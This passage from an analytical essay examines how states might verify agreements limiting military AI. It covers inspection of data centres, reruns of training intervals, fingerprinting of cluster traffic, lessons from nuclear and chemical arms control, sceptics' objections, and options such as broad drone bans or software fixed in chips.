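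That is more reassuring to a state that fears a rival will secretly overtake it, because the hidden share of computing power would shrink. It is less reassuring to a state that fears a particular ability, such as a drone that can choose its own targets, because the same hidden chips become more useful each year as developers learn to get that ability from less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave gaming chips out of their analysis, though these are enough to run a small general model.

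### Checking a computation without seeing it

Inspectors who have found a cluster still have to find out what it is computing. They could have the owner declare each training run, then check the declaration by repeating parts of the run. The owner would keep the data, the program and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, and a protected computer would rerun them and report only whether the results match the saved copies.

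Suppose the owner divides a year's work into 10,000 intervals and secretly uses 1 per cent of them to train a forbidden model. If inspectors rerun 300 intervals, they have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one that the owner declared falsely:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

The reruns would take only 3 per cent as much computing as the original work. But chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors would have to accept small mismatches, and an owner might be able to hide something in them. The owner could also train the forbidden model on undeclared chips.

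*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check what a cluster's owner declares. It would fingerprint all data passing between the cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors could compare the owner's records with the fingerprints without reading the data as it passed. The two sides would not need a processor that both trust, because the check is on the data centre's outside connection rather than on each chip. This is a sensible place to check, much like the factory gate at Votkinsk, but someone would have to make sure that the building has no second cable and that nobody carries drives in or out.

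None of these proposals would be ready to use with a suspicious rival today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but the visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps in coverage between them. It cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised the scale say nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

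Koopmanschap and Barten reply that if inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, the owner can, as a crude fallback, switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. This would protect the owner's secrets completely. But a state that has spent $6.4 billion on a data centre is unlikely to turn it off because a rival can't tell what it is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other.

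### What the proposals borrow from arms control

Several works have tried to turn the history of arms control into a plan for AI. Baker examined nuclear agreements in 2023 and, with colleagues, set out six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues compared five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, drew on the Alva Myrdal Centre's data on 99 verification mechanisms.

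| Proposal | Borrowed from arms control | Added for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baker, 2023 | Declarations, site inspections, starting small | Checks built into AI chips |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Several overlapping methods | Devices attached to chips, reruns of training |
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspection powers, extra influence for leading states, rewards for joining | Sharing safe uses of AI with members |
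| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A permanent inspectorate and a worldwide sensor network | Inspections triggered by unusual computing activity |

Baker is the most optimistic about the nuclear record. In each of three groups of treaties (against the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Soviet arsenals, and banning tests), the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures. But Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating in each group, and undetected cheating would not appear in the record. Baker's more useful finding is that every strong system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected all of a country's nuclear plants, and the superpowers opened their medium-range missile sites to inspectors before their long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system for AI early and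 closing its gaps when governments become more worried.

The 2025 report's layers make it less likely that one broken instrument will defeat the whole system. If three independent methods each miss a violation half the time, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But a device attached to a chip and a rerun of that chip's work are not independent if the owner has hidden the chip, because both will miss it. A whistleblower might still reveal it, which is one reason the report includes whistleblowers.

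Wasil and colleagues conclude from their cases that verification is essential, and they contrast the IAEA and OPCW with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Their examples also show how much inspectors depend on outsiders. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, but there was no equivalent body to investigate the Soviet programme.

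Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in two-party treaties the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with many members used an international body for about 47 per cent of their mechanisms. They recommend a new inspectorate for a worldwide AI treaty. If the two states in the running case followed precedent, they would be more likely to inspect each other, which would make it harder to find the neutral host that some schemes for testing secret models require.

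Their most original idea is an automatic trigger for inspections. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of AI services, and an unusual pattern would start an inspection. No state would have to accuse another, which no member of the chemical treaty has yet been willing to do by requesting a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave how to set the triggers to later work, but a rough calculation suggests that the number of visits need not be a problem. If the network monitored 1,000 sites and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month, inspectors would make about 120 needless visits a year, fewer than the 200 industrial inspections the OPCW planned for 2025.

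Almost every alarm would be false, so an alarm alone would be poor evidence of cheating. That could be an advantage, because a state would have little reason to feel insulted by a visit. The trigger's main weakness is its reliance on data. A government could supply false electricity figures to hide a cluster, and a small cluster might not look unusual even in accurate ones.

Hidden clusters are a weak point in the wider literature too. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven would put inspectors in data centres, seven would register chip locations, and only two would intercept communications to find undeclared sites. They found that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones, and that none assesses whether its methods would still work as the forbidden computing task gets smaller.

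### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that an inspector could find every large data centre in a country and still miss a drive in a desk or a server in a container. Even if inspectors could examine the weapons themselves, Lamberth and Scharre consider such inspections a weak option until someone solves the problem of quick software updates.

They also expect armed forces to resist. In their reading of history, arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Governments have largely given up poison gas but not the far more destructive nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. Many armed forces expect AI to transform war, so they have a strong reason to keep it and deny it to rivals.

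The proposals do little to answer this. Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and concede that these may defeat an agreement before any technical limit does. Baker does consider the politics, and notes that states have accepted disclosures that once seemed too sensitive, such as telling a rival where their nuclear missiles were based. But inspecting a drone's target recogniser might reveal how to defeat it, which knowing a missile's location does not. The comparison is more convincing for data centres, whose locations satellites often reveal anyway.

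Constant monitoring might also raise false suspicions. Lamberth and Scharre imagine a device that reports every change to a weapon's software. If an army installed a harmless improvement just before a war, the alert could convince its rival that the army had abandoned the agreement. An automatic inspection trigger might raise similar suspicions if a crisis made a data centre unusually busy.

Rules also go out of date. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas released from projectiles. At Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the ban technically allowed. AI changes faster than gas warfare did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put AI's cycle of change at 6 to 24 months and contrast this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 1997 procedures still largely work.

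A limit on training calculations would need constant revision. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a limit of 10^25 calculations would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 after three years to keep restricting the same ability. The members would have to agree on each reduction. Updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists also need every member's consent, and Wasil and colleagues describe accusations that Russia has blocked them.

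Recruiting inspectors would add to the delay. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could borrow staff from governments or companies, but then the inspected state might doubt their independence.

### Limits that might still be feasible

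Lamberth and Scharre share many of these doubts but think states could limit some military uses of AI. They propose regulating something an outsider can see, even if it isn't quite what worries the negotiators. If states fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones instead of only those with AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

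This would solve the inspection problem by making the rule much broader. The two states in the running case could ban armed drones below a certain size and count the rest, but they would lose drones they were willing to let each other keep. Both armies would probably object to this more than to the original promise, since small drones are cheap and useful.

States could also agree on rules for behaviour, such as how an uncrewed warship must act near other ships, and then watch what it does. This suits peacetime encounters at sea, though a software update could change the ship's behaviour overnight. It would not work for AI that helps command nuclear forces, because a rival cannot see that AI at work.

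Lamberth and Scharre also suggest putting approved software into hardware that nobody can rewrite. If the drone's target recogniser were part of a purpose-built chip, a technician could not replace it with a general model by connecting a cable. Inspectors would still have to check that the drone had no second processor, and the owner would have to replace the chip to fix a fault. That may be acceptable for a drone that an army expects to lose within weeks, since each new batch could carry a new chip, but it would be a heavy burden for an aircraft meant to last 20 years.

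Their fourth option is to restrict computing power, because a state can control chips more easily than software. They broadly agree with Baker on this, but warn that the control weakens as algorithms improve and more countries learn to make advanced chips.

### What governments are proposing

Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks are the closest of these to inspection, but the term could mean checks by a company's own auditors, a national regulator or foreign inspectors. Only foreign inspectors would give one state first-hand evidence about another, and the two states in the running case would need those inspectors to have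 access to weapons as well as companies.

Governments have gone further in checking exported chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that such checks could test methods that a later AI agreement might use. It describes site visits as established but invasive, and presents a new, non-invasive method that works out a chip's location from how long it takes to reply. Such a trial would fit Baker's advice to start with a limited system, but like other end-use checks, it would give no leverage over a rival that makes its own chips.

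### What a data-centre check would tell a rival

Suppose the two states in the running case open their large data centres to each other. After a year of visits and reruns, the inspectors are satisfied that neither state has trained a general model in any of them. Each state has then learned something useful about the other's future weapons, because its rival cannot have used those data centres to train a new model far better than any publicly available one, and a secret cluster big enough to do so would be expensive and hard to hide.

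But the promise was that the drones would carry only narrow models, and a state can download a general one. A small version might run on a single chip in a large drone. A bigger one could run on an eight-chip server in a lorry, powered by a diesel generator, and send instructions to many drones by radio. Inspecting data centres would not necessarily reveal either model.

Inspectors might not find the permitted model in the country's largest data centres either, even after a year of searching. Training a recogniser to pick out tanks takes far less computing than training a large language model, so an army could use a few chips in an office to train the one its drones are supposed to carry.
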